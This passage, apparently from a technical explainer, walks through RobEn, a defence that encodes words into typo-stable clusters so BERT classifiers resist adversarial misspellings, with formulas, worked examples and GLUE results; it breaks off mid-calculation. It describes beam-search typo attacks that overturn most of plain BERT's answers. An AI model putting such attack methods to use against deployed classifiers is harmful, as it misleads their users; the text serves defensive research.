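With connected-component clusters, the choice of word doesn't matter because all the candidates have the same token. The rule matters for the smaller agglomerative clusters, which separate some words that share typos. If "at" and "abet" are in different clusters, their shared typo "aet" gets the token of "at". This makes "abet" unstable, but the much more common "at" is unaffected by this typo.

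The rule is sensible but not always best. Suppose a typo could come from three words. One makes up 5 of every 10,000 words of text and has its own cluster, while the other two make up 4 each and share another cluster. The rule puts the typo in the cluster of the most frequent word, so it can destabilise the other two, which together make up 8 of every 10,000 words. Putting the typo in their cluster instead would leave only the first word at risk, which makes up 5.

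Correctly spelled words outside the vocabulary, such as rare names, can still be unstable. In the five-word example, "abbot" is not a typo of any of the five words, so it gets the "out of vocabulary" token. If the attacker deletes one "b", it becomes "abot", which is a typo of both "abet" and "about" and gets their cluster token. "Abbot" therefore has two tokens in its encoding set, even when the clusters are connected components.

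Whether an unknown word is stable depends on its distance from the vocabulary:

- If every vocabulary word is more than two allowed edits away, all the typos of the unknown word get the "out of vocabulary" token too, and the word is stable.
- If the nearest vocabulary word is exactly two edits away, as with "abbot", the unknown word has at least two tokens.
- If the nearest one is a single edit away, the unknown word takes that cluster's token, but some of its typos usually lie further out and get a different one.

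A larger vocabulary would leave fewer words unknown, but each added word could link groups of words that would otherwise stay separate, as "abet" does in the example.

### A real word for each cluster

The certificate requires only that different clusters have different tokens. Numbered labels would work for a classifier trained from scratch, because it could learn how to use each label during training. BERT, however, is pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, so it has a useful vector for "heart" but none for an invented label such as "cluster 4071".

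Jones and colleagues therefore represent each cluster by its most frequent word. This also changes as little text as possible, because the most frequent word stays the same. In the five-word example, that word is "at", so the typo "abnt" is encoded as "at" even though it could have come from "aunt" or "abet".

BERT's mask token serves as the "out of vocabulary" token. BERT was originally trained to predict words hidden by this token from the rest of the sentence, so it is a natural stand-in for an unknown word, which BERT can interpret only from context.

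*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example of an encoded sentence. The original is from a news item about Alex Trebek, host of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, who was "recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles". The encoded version describes "alex think, heart of jeopardy!", who is "recovering from a mother heart attack in less angeles". Four words have changed. The capitals are also gone, but this is harmless because the version of BERT in these experiments ignores case.

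All four replacements keep the first and last letters of the original. Only "Los" and "less" share a typo. The other pairs are at least three edits apart, so only a chain of intermediate words can connect them. The table gives possible chains, which may differ from those in the actual clusters.

| Original | Encoded | Possible chain | Shared typos along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los | less | los, less | les |
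| host | heart | host, hurt, heart | hust, hert |
| minor | mother | minor, motor, mother | mitor, mothr |
| Trebek | think | trebek, trek, trick, think | treek, trik, thick |

The last chain assumes that "Trebek" is in the vocabulary. If it isn't, it must be a typo of some word in the cluster that contains "think".

"Host" and "heart" now have the same token, so "heart" appears twice in the encoded sentence. BERT may still infer from the adjacent "attack" that one of them refers to the organ. It has much less context for interpreting "mother" in "mother heart attack", because nothing in the sentence indicates that the original word described how serious the attack was. The longer words "recovering", "attack" and "Angeles" are unchanged, as expected if long words have fewer neighbours.

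Nguyen and Chen encoded this sentence with agglomerative clusters, which are meant to preserve more distinctions than connected components do. Connected components would not separate any of these pairs, because words in the same agglomerative cluster always belong to the same component. The agglomerative method merges only groups that an edge connects.

A typo corrector of the kind Pruthi and colleagues proposed damaged the same sentence differently. It kept "host" and "minor" but marked "Alex", "Trebek", "Jeopardy" and "recovering" as unknown. A reader can see where the corrector lost a word, whereas RobEn's replacements look like ordinary words.

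### Scrambled letters give exact clusters

Long chains result from the typos that RobEn allows, and some other attacks do not produce them. Jones and colleagues also studied an attacker who may reorder the interior letters of each word but may not add, remove or replace any. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016), whose title is scrambled this way, describes such text as only slightly harder for people to read, while ordinary spelling checkers perform poorly on it. However, Nguyen and Chen cite other studies in which swapped letters sometimes made text incomprehensible.

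For this attack, the encoder can compute an exact key from a word's spelling. The key consists of the first letter, the interior letters in alphabetical order, and the last letter. Scrambling the interior letters doesn't change the key.

| Word | Key |
|---|---|
| trail | t + air + l |
| trial | t + air + l |
| minor | m + ino + r |
| mother | m + ehot + r |

"Trail" and "trial" have the same key and must share a cluster, because the attacker can turn either word into the other. Scrambling cannot turn "minor" and "mother" into the same string, because their keys differ.

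Two words share a typo only if they have the same key, and then their typo sets are identical. If one word shares a typo with a second, and the second shares one with a third, all three have the same key, and the attacker can turn the first directly into the third. Each connected component is therefore a group of words with the same key. With one-edit typos, however, typo sets can overlap partially, as those of "at", "abet" and "about" do, and these partial overlaps link words into chains.

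The key also solves the problem of unknown words. Every string has a key, whether or not it is in the vocabulary, and all its scrambled versions have the same key. If no vocabulary word has that key, the string and its scrambled versions all get the "out of vocabulary" token. A sentence and its scrambled versions therefore share exactly one encoding, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy. BERT averaged 81.4% on both across the six tasks.

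The number of typos an attack allows has little to do with how hard the attack is to encode. Shuffling the ten interior letters of "perturbation", which include two "r"s and two "t"s, gives 10!/(2 × 2) = 907,200 different orders, while the one-edit attack allows only 546 versions of the word. Shuffling is still easier to handle because any two words have either exactly the same typos or none in common.

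Each kind of attack needs its own clusters, and the code from Jones and colleagues builds them separately. The key does not protect against a missing letter, since deleting the "t" from "mother" changes the key from m + ehot + r to m + eho + r. Clusters for one-edit typos do not guarantee robustness to an attacker who rearranges all the interior letters of a word.

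## Trading stability against fidelity

Agglomerative clustering keeps common words such as "at" and "about" in separate clusters, which slightly reduces stability. Jones and colleagues decided which words to merge by scoring stability and fidelity and adding the two scores.

### The two extremes

An encoding that maps every word to the same token is perfectly stable but preserves only the number of words in a sentence. Giving each vocabulary word its own token preserves every distinction between those words, but many that share typos are then unstable.

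Every other clustering lies between these two. Merging two clusters never increases the number of tokens an attacker can reach from a word, so stability stays the same or improves. It also never restores a lost distinction, so fidelity stays the same or falls. The developer has to find the merges that gain the most stability with the least loss of fidelity.

Fidelity is harder to measure than stability because the distinctions that matter depend on the task. Jones and colleagues give an example with whole numbers. A classifier that predicts the remainder after division by 2 can treat 2 and 6 as the same input, but one that predicts the remainder after division by 3 has to tell them apart, because the remainders are 2 and 0. When an encoder is meant for many tasks, the distinctions each one requires aren't known in advance, so Jones and colleagues count every merger of different words as a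 loss.

### A formula for stability

The stability of a clustering C is

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · |Bπ(w)|

The sum runs over all vocabulary words w, where ρ(w) is w's share of all occurrences of vocabulary words and |Bπ(w)| is the number of cluster tokens in w's encoding set. The sum is therefore the average number of tokens an attacker can reach from a word of ordinary text. The minus sign makes higher values better, and the best possible value is −1.

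Suppose a language consists only of the five words from the typo graph, with the invented frequencies below. The table shows which tokens an attacker can reach if each word has its own token.

| Word | Frequency | Possible tokens | Frequency × number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 0.50 | at | 0.50 |
| about | 0.30 | about | 0.30 |
| aunt | 0.10 | aunt, at | 0.20 |
| abrupt | 0.06 | abrupt, about | 0.12 |
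| abet | 0.04 | abet, at, aunt, about | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.28 |

Shared typos go to the most frequent candidate, so "at" and "about" are stable, while "abet" loses all the typos it shares with other words. This clustering has a stability of −1.28.

Small differences in this average matter because the number of possible encodings of a sentence is the product of the number of possible tokens for each word. If words occurred independently, a 20-word sentence would have an average of 1.28^20 ≈ 139 encodings at 1.28 tokens per word, and about 2.2 at 1.04 tokens per word.

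### A formula for fidelity

The fidelity formula is based on an argument about how classifiers learn from shared tokens. If "at" and "abet" share a token, the classifier sees that token mostly in training sentences that originally contained "at", and learns to treat it much like "at". The encoding therefore loses little on sentences with "at" but a lot on sentences with "abet".

To express this, Jones and colleagues give each word w a vector v(w) with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. The vector μ of a cluster is the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. Fidelity compares each word with its cluster:

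Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ‖²

Here μ belongs to the cluster that contains w, and ‖v(w) − μ‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors. The highest possible value is 0, which requires every word to have its own cluster.

The formula simplifies. Let P be the total frequency of a cluster's words and sᵢ = ρ(wᵢ)/P the share of word i within the cluster. The cluster vector then has the value sᵢ in the position of word i. The distance between that word and its cluster is

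‖v(wᵢ) − μ‖² = (1 − sᵢ)² + Σ sⱼ² (over all other words j)
= 1 − 2sᵢ + S

where S is the sum of the squared shares of all words in the cluster. Multiplying by the word's frequency, P·sᵢ, and adding up over the cluster gives

fidelity loss = P(1 − 2S + S) = P(1 − S)

A cluster's fidelity loss is its total frequency times one minus the sum of its words' squared shares of that frequency. Suppose someone sees only the cluster tokens of a text and guesses each original word by picking from its cluster at random, in proportion to how common the words are. The losses of all clusters add up to the fraction of words this person would guess wrong on average.

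For two words with frequencies a and b, the loss is

(a + b) · (1 − (a² + b²)/(a + b)²) = 2ab/(a + b)

| Merged words | Frequencies | Fidelity loss |
|---|---|---|
| at, about | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.375 |
| at, aunt | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.167 |
| at, abet | 0.50 and 0.04 | 0.074 |
| abrupt, abet | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.048 |

The loss from merging two words is always between the frequency of the rarer word and twice that frequency, so merging a rare word into a common one adds little loss. Most of that loss comes from the rare word. When "at" and "abet" merge, the squared distance to the cluster vector is 0.011 for "at" and 1.715 for "abet". Even after weighting by frequency, "abet" accounts for 93% of the loss.

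### Combining the two

The final objective is a weighted sum:

Φ(C) = γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C)

The weight γ (gamma) ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, only stability counts, so the best clusters are the connected components. At 1, only fidelity counts, so every word stays separate.

The RobEn paper mistakenly describes Φ as a quantity to minimise in the sentence introducing the formula, in the appendix and in the appendix's pseudocode. Φ should be maximised, because Stab and Fid are both negative sums for which higher values are better, and another passage correctly describes merging the clusters that increase Φ the most. In the five-word example with γ = 0.3, every possible first merge increases Φ, so a program that minimised Φ would stop immediately and leave all the words separate. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the published agglomerative clusters do merge many words.

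### Agglomerative clustering

There are far too many ways to group 100,000 words to compare them all. Jones and colleagues use agglomerative clustering, a standard technique that builds groups by repeated merging. With the sign corrected, the steps are:

1. Put every vocabulary word in its own cluster.
2. List all pairs of clusters that an edge of the typo graph connects, meaning that some word in one cluster shares a typo with some word in the other.
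3. For each pair, compute what Φ would be if the two clusters merged.
4. If no merge would increase Φ, stop.
5. Otherwise, carry out the merge that increases Φ the most, represent the new cluster by its most frequent word, and return to step 2.

The paper gives the running time as O(N²E), where N is the number of words and E the number of edges. The algorithm makes at most N merges, compares at most E pairs before each merge, and uses about N operations per comparison. For 100,000 words, N² alone is 10 billion. This bound is a worst case, and a careful program can avoid much of the work because a merge changes Φ only through the words in the two clusters and their neighbours in the graph.

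The code that Jones and colleagues released uses the connected components to split the work into two parallel jobs and then combines the results. The split is harmless because words in different components share no typos, so a merge in one component has no effect on the gains available in another.

### A worked run

The table shows how the algorithm clusters the five-word language with γ = 0.3.

| Stage | Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
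|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | at / about / aunt / abrupt / abet | −1.280 | 0 | −0.896 |
| First merge | at, aunt / about / abrupt / abet | −1.140 | −0.167 | −0.848 |
| Second merge | at, aunt / about, abrupt / abet | −1.080 | −0.267 | −0.836 |
| Third merge | at, aunt / about, abrupt, abet | −1.040 | −0.329 | −0.827 |
| Rejected | all five together | −1.000 | −0.645 | −0.893 |

At the start, five pairs are connected. Merging "at" and "aunt" would raise Φ to −0.848, while the other four merges would leave it between −0.884 and −0.890. Merging "at" and "aunt" makes "aunt" stable. It also reduces the number of tokens "abet" can reach from four to three, because "at" and "aunt" now share one.

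The next merge is "about" with "abrupt", which makes "abrupt" stable. "Abet" could then join either cluster. Joining "about" gives −0.8266 and joining "at" gives −0.8274, so the algorithm chooses "about" by a margin of less than 0.001. Slightly different frequencies would have reversed this choice.

The only remaining merge would put all the words together. This would make "abet" stable, raising Stab by 0.04, but it would also make "at" and "about" indistinguishable, lowering Fid by 0.316. After weighting, the gain is 0.028 and the loss is 0.095, so the algorithm stops.

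In the resulting encoding, "aunt" becomes "at", while "abrupt" and "abet" become "about". The sentences "they shouted at her" and "they shouted about her" have different encodings again, but "abet" remains unstable.

The algorithm never undoes a merge, so it may miss the best clustering. In this example, it finds the best of the 52 ways to group five words.

### When a merge pays off

Merging a rare word with others loses little fidelity, but it also gains little stability because few sentences contain the word. Whether a merge is worthwhile depends on the ratio of stability gained to fidelity lost.

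Consider two words that share typos only with each other, with frequencies a and b, where a is the larger. If they are separate, the rarer word has two possible tokens. Merging them raises Stab by b and lowers Fid by 2ab/(a + b). The merge increases Φ if

(1 − γ) · b > γ · 2ab/(a + b)

The fidelity loss is at most 2b, so with γ below 1/3 such a pair merges no matter how frequent its words are. If one word is an allowed typo of the other, the attacker can also change the token of the more common word, which further strengthens the case for merging.

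Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3. At this value, the algorithm keeps words apart only in components of three or more words, and mainly where rare words link groups of common ones. In the five-word example, "abet" has a frequency of 0.04, and the last possible merge would join two clusters with total frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4.

In this example, the algorithm would merge all five words if γ were below about 0.11 and none of them if γ were above about 0.46. These thresholds depend on the invented frequencies.

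### Varying the weight on film reviews

Jones and colleagues tested how γ affects a real classifier by building clusters for several values of γ and training BERT on SST-2 film reviews with each. As γ increased, standard accuracy rose and the gap between standard and robust accuracy widened. Robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

| Accuracy on SST-2 | γ = 0 (connected components) | γ = 0.3 (agglomerative) |
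|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Robust | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The peak arises because separating words gives the classifier more information but also gives the attacker more encodings to choose from. When γ is small, nearly every correct answer is also robust, so the information gained by separating more words raises robust accuracy too. When γ is large, more reviews have several encodings, and the classifier gets more of these reviews wrong under at least one encoding.

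Robust accuracy is slightly higher at γ = 0.3 than at γ = 0, even though more reviews have several encodings at γ = 0.3, so the classifier usually gives the right label to all of a review's encodings.

On these test reviews, raising γ from 0 to 0.3 improved robust accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points but standard accuracy by 2.5. Agglomerative clusters therefore help mainly on clean text in this task. A developer who expects few attacks might prefer a larger γ than the one that maximises robust accuracy.

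The best value may be different for a task that depends on finer distinctions than SST-2 does.

### What the fidelity measure leaves out

In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo describe fidelity as a proxy for a classifier's expected performance. The proxy is rough because it depends only on word frequencies.

Every word has a 1 in a different position of its vector, so any two words are equally far apart, whatever they mean. "Best" and "bust" differ by one letter, as do "Tom" and "Tim". If all four words were equally common, merging either pair would cause the same fidelity loss. But for a classifier of film reviews, confusing "best" with "bust" is much worse than confusing two names.

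For other tasks, the names matter. Nguyen and Chen give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Tom testified against John" contradicts "Tom refused to turn on his friend". If the second sentence is about Tim, the contradiction probably disappears. An encoder that merges the two names makes these cases identical, so no classifier that uses its output can get both right.

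Another weakness is that the word frequencies come from general English. Prepositions such as "at" and "about" are very common, so merging them has a high fidelity loss, even though a review is usually easy to classify without them. "Miserable" is rare, so merging it with another rare word has almost no fidelity loss, even though it may decide a review's label.

Jones and colleagues mention that one could use ordinary word vectors, which reflect how words are used, but they chose the simpler vectors to avoid further assumptions. Word vectors would lower the penalty for merging words with similar uses, but they might not preserve differences in sentiment, since words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and have similar vectors.

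A single fidelity value cannot predict how much accuracy is lost on each task. With the same agglomerative clusters, BERT's standard accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points on MRPC, a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing, but by 15.5 points on MNLI, a set of natural language inference problems.

The measure can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores context. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied words that become identical when one ignores the order of their interior letters, such as "form" and "from". They hid such words in about 2.55 million sentences from the British National Corpus and had BERT choose between the candidates. It chose correctly in 96.58% of cases. It was nearly always right for "form" and "from", but its accuracy for "spectre" and "sceptre" was only 39.1%.

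These figures are probably too favourable for RobEn. The words around the hidden one were intact, whereas RobEn may also have replaced the neighbours that would help BERT infer it. The groups were also small, with 1,372 words collapsing into 681 forms, about two words per form.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text with the interior letters of each word in alphabetical order. After equal training, the first model averaged 0.712 on eight language tasks and the second averaged 0.675. With four times as much training, the second reached 0.709, although the first did not get the extra training. A model can therefore learn to compensate for many mergers, but again not equally well for every task. The second model ended up almost level with the first on film reviews, at 0.842 against 0.847, but scored 0.138 against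 0.195 on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

Nguyen and Chen later measured fidelity more directly by counting how many words the encoder leaves unchanged. This count does not depend on a word's frequency in general English, but it too treats all changes as equally harmful.

### The same tradeoff in images

Earlier work on images faced the same tradeoff. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) wanted features that barely change when someone alters an image slightly. A constant feature would meet that requirement, so they also required features to vary substantially across the dataset. The first requirement corresponds to stability and the second to fidelity.

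Their construction resembles the typo graph. They connect any two images within a chosen distance of each other, then compute the feature that differs as little as possible between connected images while still varying across the whole set. If the graph has two components, the feature has one value for each. Suppose images in the same component are at most 4 units apart, images in different components are at least 10 units apart, and the graph connects images up to 6 units apart. Altering each image by 1 unit then cannot move an image to the other component, so the feature is perfectly stable.

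Neither the fidelity formula nor the requirement that a feature vary uses labels. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their features are not guaranteed in advance to contain any information about the classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple classifier using these features outperformed a network with adversarial training when the alterations were large. However, the attack images had been designed to fool that network, so the test was easier for the simple classifier.

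The closest precedent for RobEn is a method that merges pixel values. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel with the nearest of a fixed set of values before passing the image to a network. Small changes to a pixel then have no effect unless they push it closer to a different value in the set.

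On MNIST, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. Two codes and retraining were enough to raise accuracy under attack to 80.9%, while standard accuracy stayed at about 99%.

The method worked poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the results after retraining.

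| Codes | Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 43.4% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 37.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| No merging | 95.0% | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pixel values are distributed. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so two codes represent them well and few pixels lie near the boundary. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million different colours with no clear gaps between them, so using few codes gives very different colours the same code, while using many puts the boundaries so close together that small changes cross them.

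English spelling falls between these cases. Many long words have no close neighbours, like the pixels of MNIST, but short words are crowded together, like the colours of CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues also certified predictions the way RobEn does, by running the network on every combination of codes an attacker could produce. With changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, they certified 96.43% of the MNIST test images. With changes of up to 20%, 74.38% of the images had too many combinations to check, and the certified share fell to 24.96%. RobEn's test examples, by contrast, rarely had too many encodings to check.

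Too much stability can also cause errors that robust accuracy does not measure. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 40% of the brightness range. They altered images by hand, within this limit, to make people see a different digit. People did so for 88% of the altered images, but the classifier agreed with them on only 12%. The certificate guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original answer, even where the alteration had made that answer wrong.

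The typo rules create the same problem when an allowed edit turns one real word into another. Replacing "Tom" with "Tim" counts as a typo, so a classifier is robust only if it gives the same answer for both, even when the correct answer differs. Ideally, the rules would allow only edits that preserve the correct label. In a related result, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

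## Results on six language tasks

An encoder is worth using if it improves accuracy under attack by more than it reduces accuracy on clean text. Jones and colleagues measured both effects on six tasks, using the same encoder throughout and training a separate classifier for each task.

### The tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine language-understanding tasks into one benchmark, drawing on existing datasets. Jones and colleagues used the six tasks below.

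| Task | What the classifier decides | Source of the text | Classes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a review favourable? | film reviews | 2 | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | online news | 2 | 3,700 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | the website Quora | 2 | 364,000 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or do neither? | ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | 3 | 393,000 |
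| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | Wikipedia | 2 | 105,000 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | news and Wikipedia | 2 | 2,500 |

The paper leaves out two GLUE tasks that are scored by correlation, because correlation is calculated over a whole test set and doesn't mark individual examples right or wrong. It also leaves out WNLI, because most systems did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer.

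For SST-2 and MRPC, they reported accuracy on the test sets. The test labels of the other four tasks are not public, so they used the development sets instead. Researchers normally use development sets to compare settings, but to avoid tuning on the examples used for evaluation, they tuned the training settings on a fifth of the training data. They chose the weight γ, which balances stability against fidelity, on the SST-2 development set.

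### The systems and the attacks

Every system used the case-insensitive version of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models. The three baselines were plain BERT, BERT with data augmentation (four randomly misspelled copies of each training example), and BERT behind the typo corrector from Pruthi and colleagues. Jones and colleagues trained a new corrector for each task on misspelled versions of its training sentences, and replaced every unknown word with the neutral word "a". Of the two RobEn systems, one used connected-component clusters and the other used agglomerative clusters.

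The attacker could make one edit inside every word. Against the baselines, Jones and colleagues used a beam search that kept the five most promising versions of the sentence after each word. The search tried four random typos of each short word and the deletions of each long one. With about five typos per word, a 20-word sentence takes around 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 runs of the classifier. For RobEn, they computed exact robust accuracy by checking every encoding, except on the very few examples with too many encodings.

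The table gives standard accuracy for each system, followed by attack accuracy for the baselines and robust accuracy for RobEn. All figures are percentages.

| System and measure | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, standard | 93.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 71.1 | 86.2 |
| Plain BERT, attack | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
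| BERT with data augmentation, standard | 92.2 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT with data augmentation, attack | 17.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| BERT with typo corrector, standard | 89.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| BERT with typo corrector, attack | 53.2 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| Connected components, standard | 80.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 52.7 | 72.7 |
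| Connected components, robust | 80.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 70.0 |
| Agglomerative, standard | 83.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 | 76.1 |
| Agglomerative, robust | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 71.3 |

### What happened to the baselines

The attack, which searched a few hundred versions of each input, reduced plain BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 6.6%, overturning about 92% of its correct answers. On MNLI and QNLI, fewer than one answer in a hundred stayed correct.

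Data augmentation raised average attack accuracy only to 12.2% and lowered accuracy on clean text by 3.1 percentage points. On MRPC and RTE, the augmented classifier did worse under attack than plain BERT. These two tasks have the fewest training examples, so their augmented copies contained the fewest different misspellings. That may explain why augmentation did not help on these tasks, but not why it lowered attack accuracy on MRPC from 10.0% to 1.0%.

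The typo corrector was the strongest baseline, with 35.3% accuracy under attack. It lowered average accuracy on clean text by 8.0 points, to 78.2%. Agglomerative clusters lowered it by 10.1 points, only about two more than the corrector. RobEn was more accurate than the corrector on MRPC and RTE, while the corrector was ahead by 6.5 points on SST-2.

Under attack, agglomerative clusters averaged 71.3% accuracy, 36 points higher than the corrector's 35.3%. The true lead is probably larger, because the 71.3% accounts for every allowed typo, while the corrector's score is only an upper bound.

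Jones and colleagues also ran the beam search against their own systems. With agglomerative clusters, it lowered average accuracy from 76.1% to 73.4%, while the exact check lowered it to 71.3%. The search therefore missed more than two fifths of the examples in which a typo could overturn a correct answer, even though most examples have only a few encodings. One likely reason is that it tried only deletions on long words, so it never reached tokens that require an insertion or a substitution. The corrector's accuracy under attack could therefore be far above its robust accuracy, while plain BERT's is already too low to fall much further.

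### Two sources of loss

Plain BERT has a standard accuracy of 86.2%, and RobEn with agglomerative clusters has a robust accuracy of 71.3%. The difference of 14.9 points has two parts:

- 86.2 − 76.1 = 10.1 points are the cost of encoding. The classifier makes these additional errors even on correctly spelled text, because the encoder has merged words it needed to tell apart.
- 76.1 − 71.3 = 4.8 points are the cost of the remaining instability. The classifier gets these examples right when nobody has misspelled them, but some allowed typo leads to an encoding that it gets wrong.

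About two thirds of the loss thus occurs without any attacker. The same calculation for each task shows where the cost falls.

| Task | Lost by encoding | Lost to instability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| QQP | 6.3 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| SST-2 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 13.1 |
| QNLI | 12.0 | 4.7 | 16.7 |
| RTE | 11.9 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| MNLI | 15.5 | 6.3 | 21.8 |

Scores fall by more than 21 points on both MNLI and RTE, compared with 13.1 on SST-2. In MNLI and RTE, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer can depend on a single name, number or preposition. The film reviews in SST-2 usually contain several signs of the reviewer's opinion, so a classifier can often judge them correctly even if it misses one.

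The two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, lose the least accuracy, plausibly because many of their examples can be decided by counting the words the two sentences share. The encoder always gives the same word the same token, so words that matched before encoding still match afterwards. QNLI loses more, and counting shared words works less well there because Wang and colleagues removed question–sentence pairs with little word overlap when they built the dataset.

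The loss to instability also depends on two factors, the share of examples that have more than one encoding and the share of those in which an extra encoding turns a correct answer into an error. In SST-2, 34.4% of examples have several encodings, and the attacker overturns a correct answer in 2.4% of all examples, which is 7% of those with several. RTE is worse on both factors, since 74.8% of examples have several encodings and the attacker overturns 9.4% of all examples, or about 13% of those with several. Across the six tasks, this second share lies between 6% and 13%, so even an attacker who can change the encoding usually can't overturn a correct answer.

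With connected-component clusters, by contrast, encoding accounts for 13.5 points of the loss on average and instability for 2.7. Every vocabulary word is stable with these clusters, so the 2.7 points come entirely from examples with words outside the vocabulary. The loss to instability is only 0.5 points on SST-2 but 6.1 on RTE, whose news and encyclopedia texts probably contain many rare names.

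Moving from connected components to agglomerative clusters recovers 3.4 points of the encoding loss and adds about 2 points of instability, for a net gain of 1.3 points in robust accuracy. (Jones and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 points in standard accuracy, but that figure is the difference between the two attack accuracies.) On QQP, however, connected components were slightly more robust, at 82.2% against 81.4%.

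### Comparison with a constant answer

A classifier that ignores the text and always predicts the most common label is perfectly robust to typos. Its robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy, which is the share of examples with that label. A useful defence must have higher robust accuracy than this.

The most common class makes up 66.5% of MRPC's test set, where 1,147 of the 1,725 pairs have the same meaning, according to *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) gives shares of 63.2% for QQP and 50.5% for QNLI. It also gives 52.9% and 52.5% for the two halves of RTE's development set, or 52.7% overall. The classes of SST-2 and MNLI are roughly balanced, so the share is about half for SST-2 and a third for MNLI.

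The last column of the table gives RobEn's lead over the constant answer in robust accuracy as a percentage of plain BERT's lead on clean text. On MRPC, for example, BERT leads by 87.7 − 66.5 = 21.2 points on clean text, and RobEn leads by 80.9 − 66.5 = 14.4 points under attack, which is 68% of BERT's lead.

| Task | Constant answer | Plain BERT, standard | Agglomerative, robust | Advantage kept |
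|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 50% | 93.8% | 80.7% | about 70% |
| MRPC | 66.5% | 87.7% | 80.9% | 68% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 91.3% | 81.4% | 65% |
| MNLI | about 33% | 84.6% | 62.8% | about 57% |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 56% |
| RTE | 52.7% | 71.1% | 49.8% | none |

By this measure, MRPC no longer stands out. Its loss of 6.8 points looked small partly because two thirds of its examples have the same answer, which leaves a classifier little room to lose accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the F1 score for MRPC and QQP because their classes are uneven, but Jones and colleagues report only accuracy.

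A program that ignores the text and gives one constant answer per task would average about 53% over the six tasks. Under attack, every baseline averages less than that, including the typo corrector at 35.3%. The corrector beats the constant answer only on SST-2, by about three points. RobEn averages 36 points more than the best baseline under attack, and about 18 points more than the constant answer.

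On RTE, RobEn's robust accuracy of 49.8% is 138 correct answers out of 277, eight fewer than always choosing the more common label would get. With so few examples, chance typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about three points in either direction, so the result does not show that RobEn is worse than guessing, but it also gives no evidence of useful robustness on RTE. Jones and colleagues excluded WNLI because most systems could not beat the more common label there, and the same objection applies to their robust accuracy on RTE.

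With connected components, standard accuracy on RTE is 52.7%, the same as the share of the most common label. But the classifier must have predicted other labels for some inputs, because its robust accuracy is lower, at 46.6%. If it had always predicted the same label, typos could not have changed its answers, and the two accuracies would be equal.

Results on RTE also vary unusually widely between training runs. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) compares ten successful and ten failed attempts to train BERT on this task. In the failed attempts, the error on the training data hardly moved from its starting value. The paper's explanation is that a fixed number of passes through a small dataset gives too few training steps. Jones and colleagues report a single figure per system and task, so their results don't show how much of RTE's 11.9-point encoding loss would recur with a different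 random start.

### How many inputs must be under attack

The averages allow a rough estimate of when the encoder pays for itself. Suppose that a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker who is at least as effective as the beam search, and that all errors are equally costly. Plain BERT then has an average accuracy of at most

86.2 − (86.2 − 6.6)p = 86.2 − 79.6p

and RobEn with agglomerative clusters has at least

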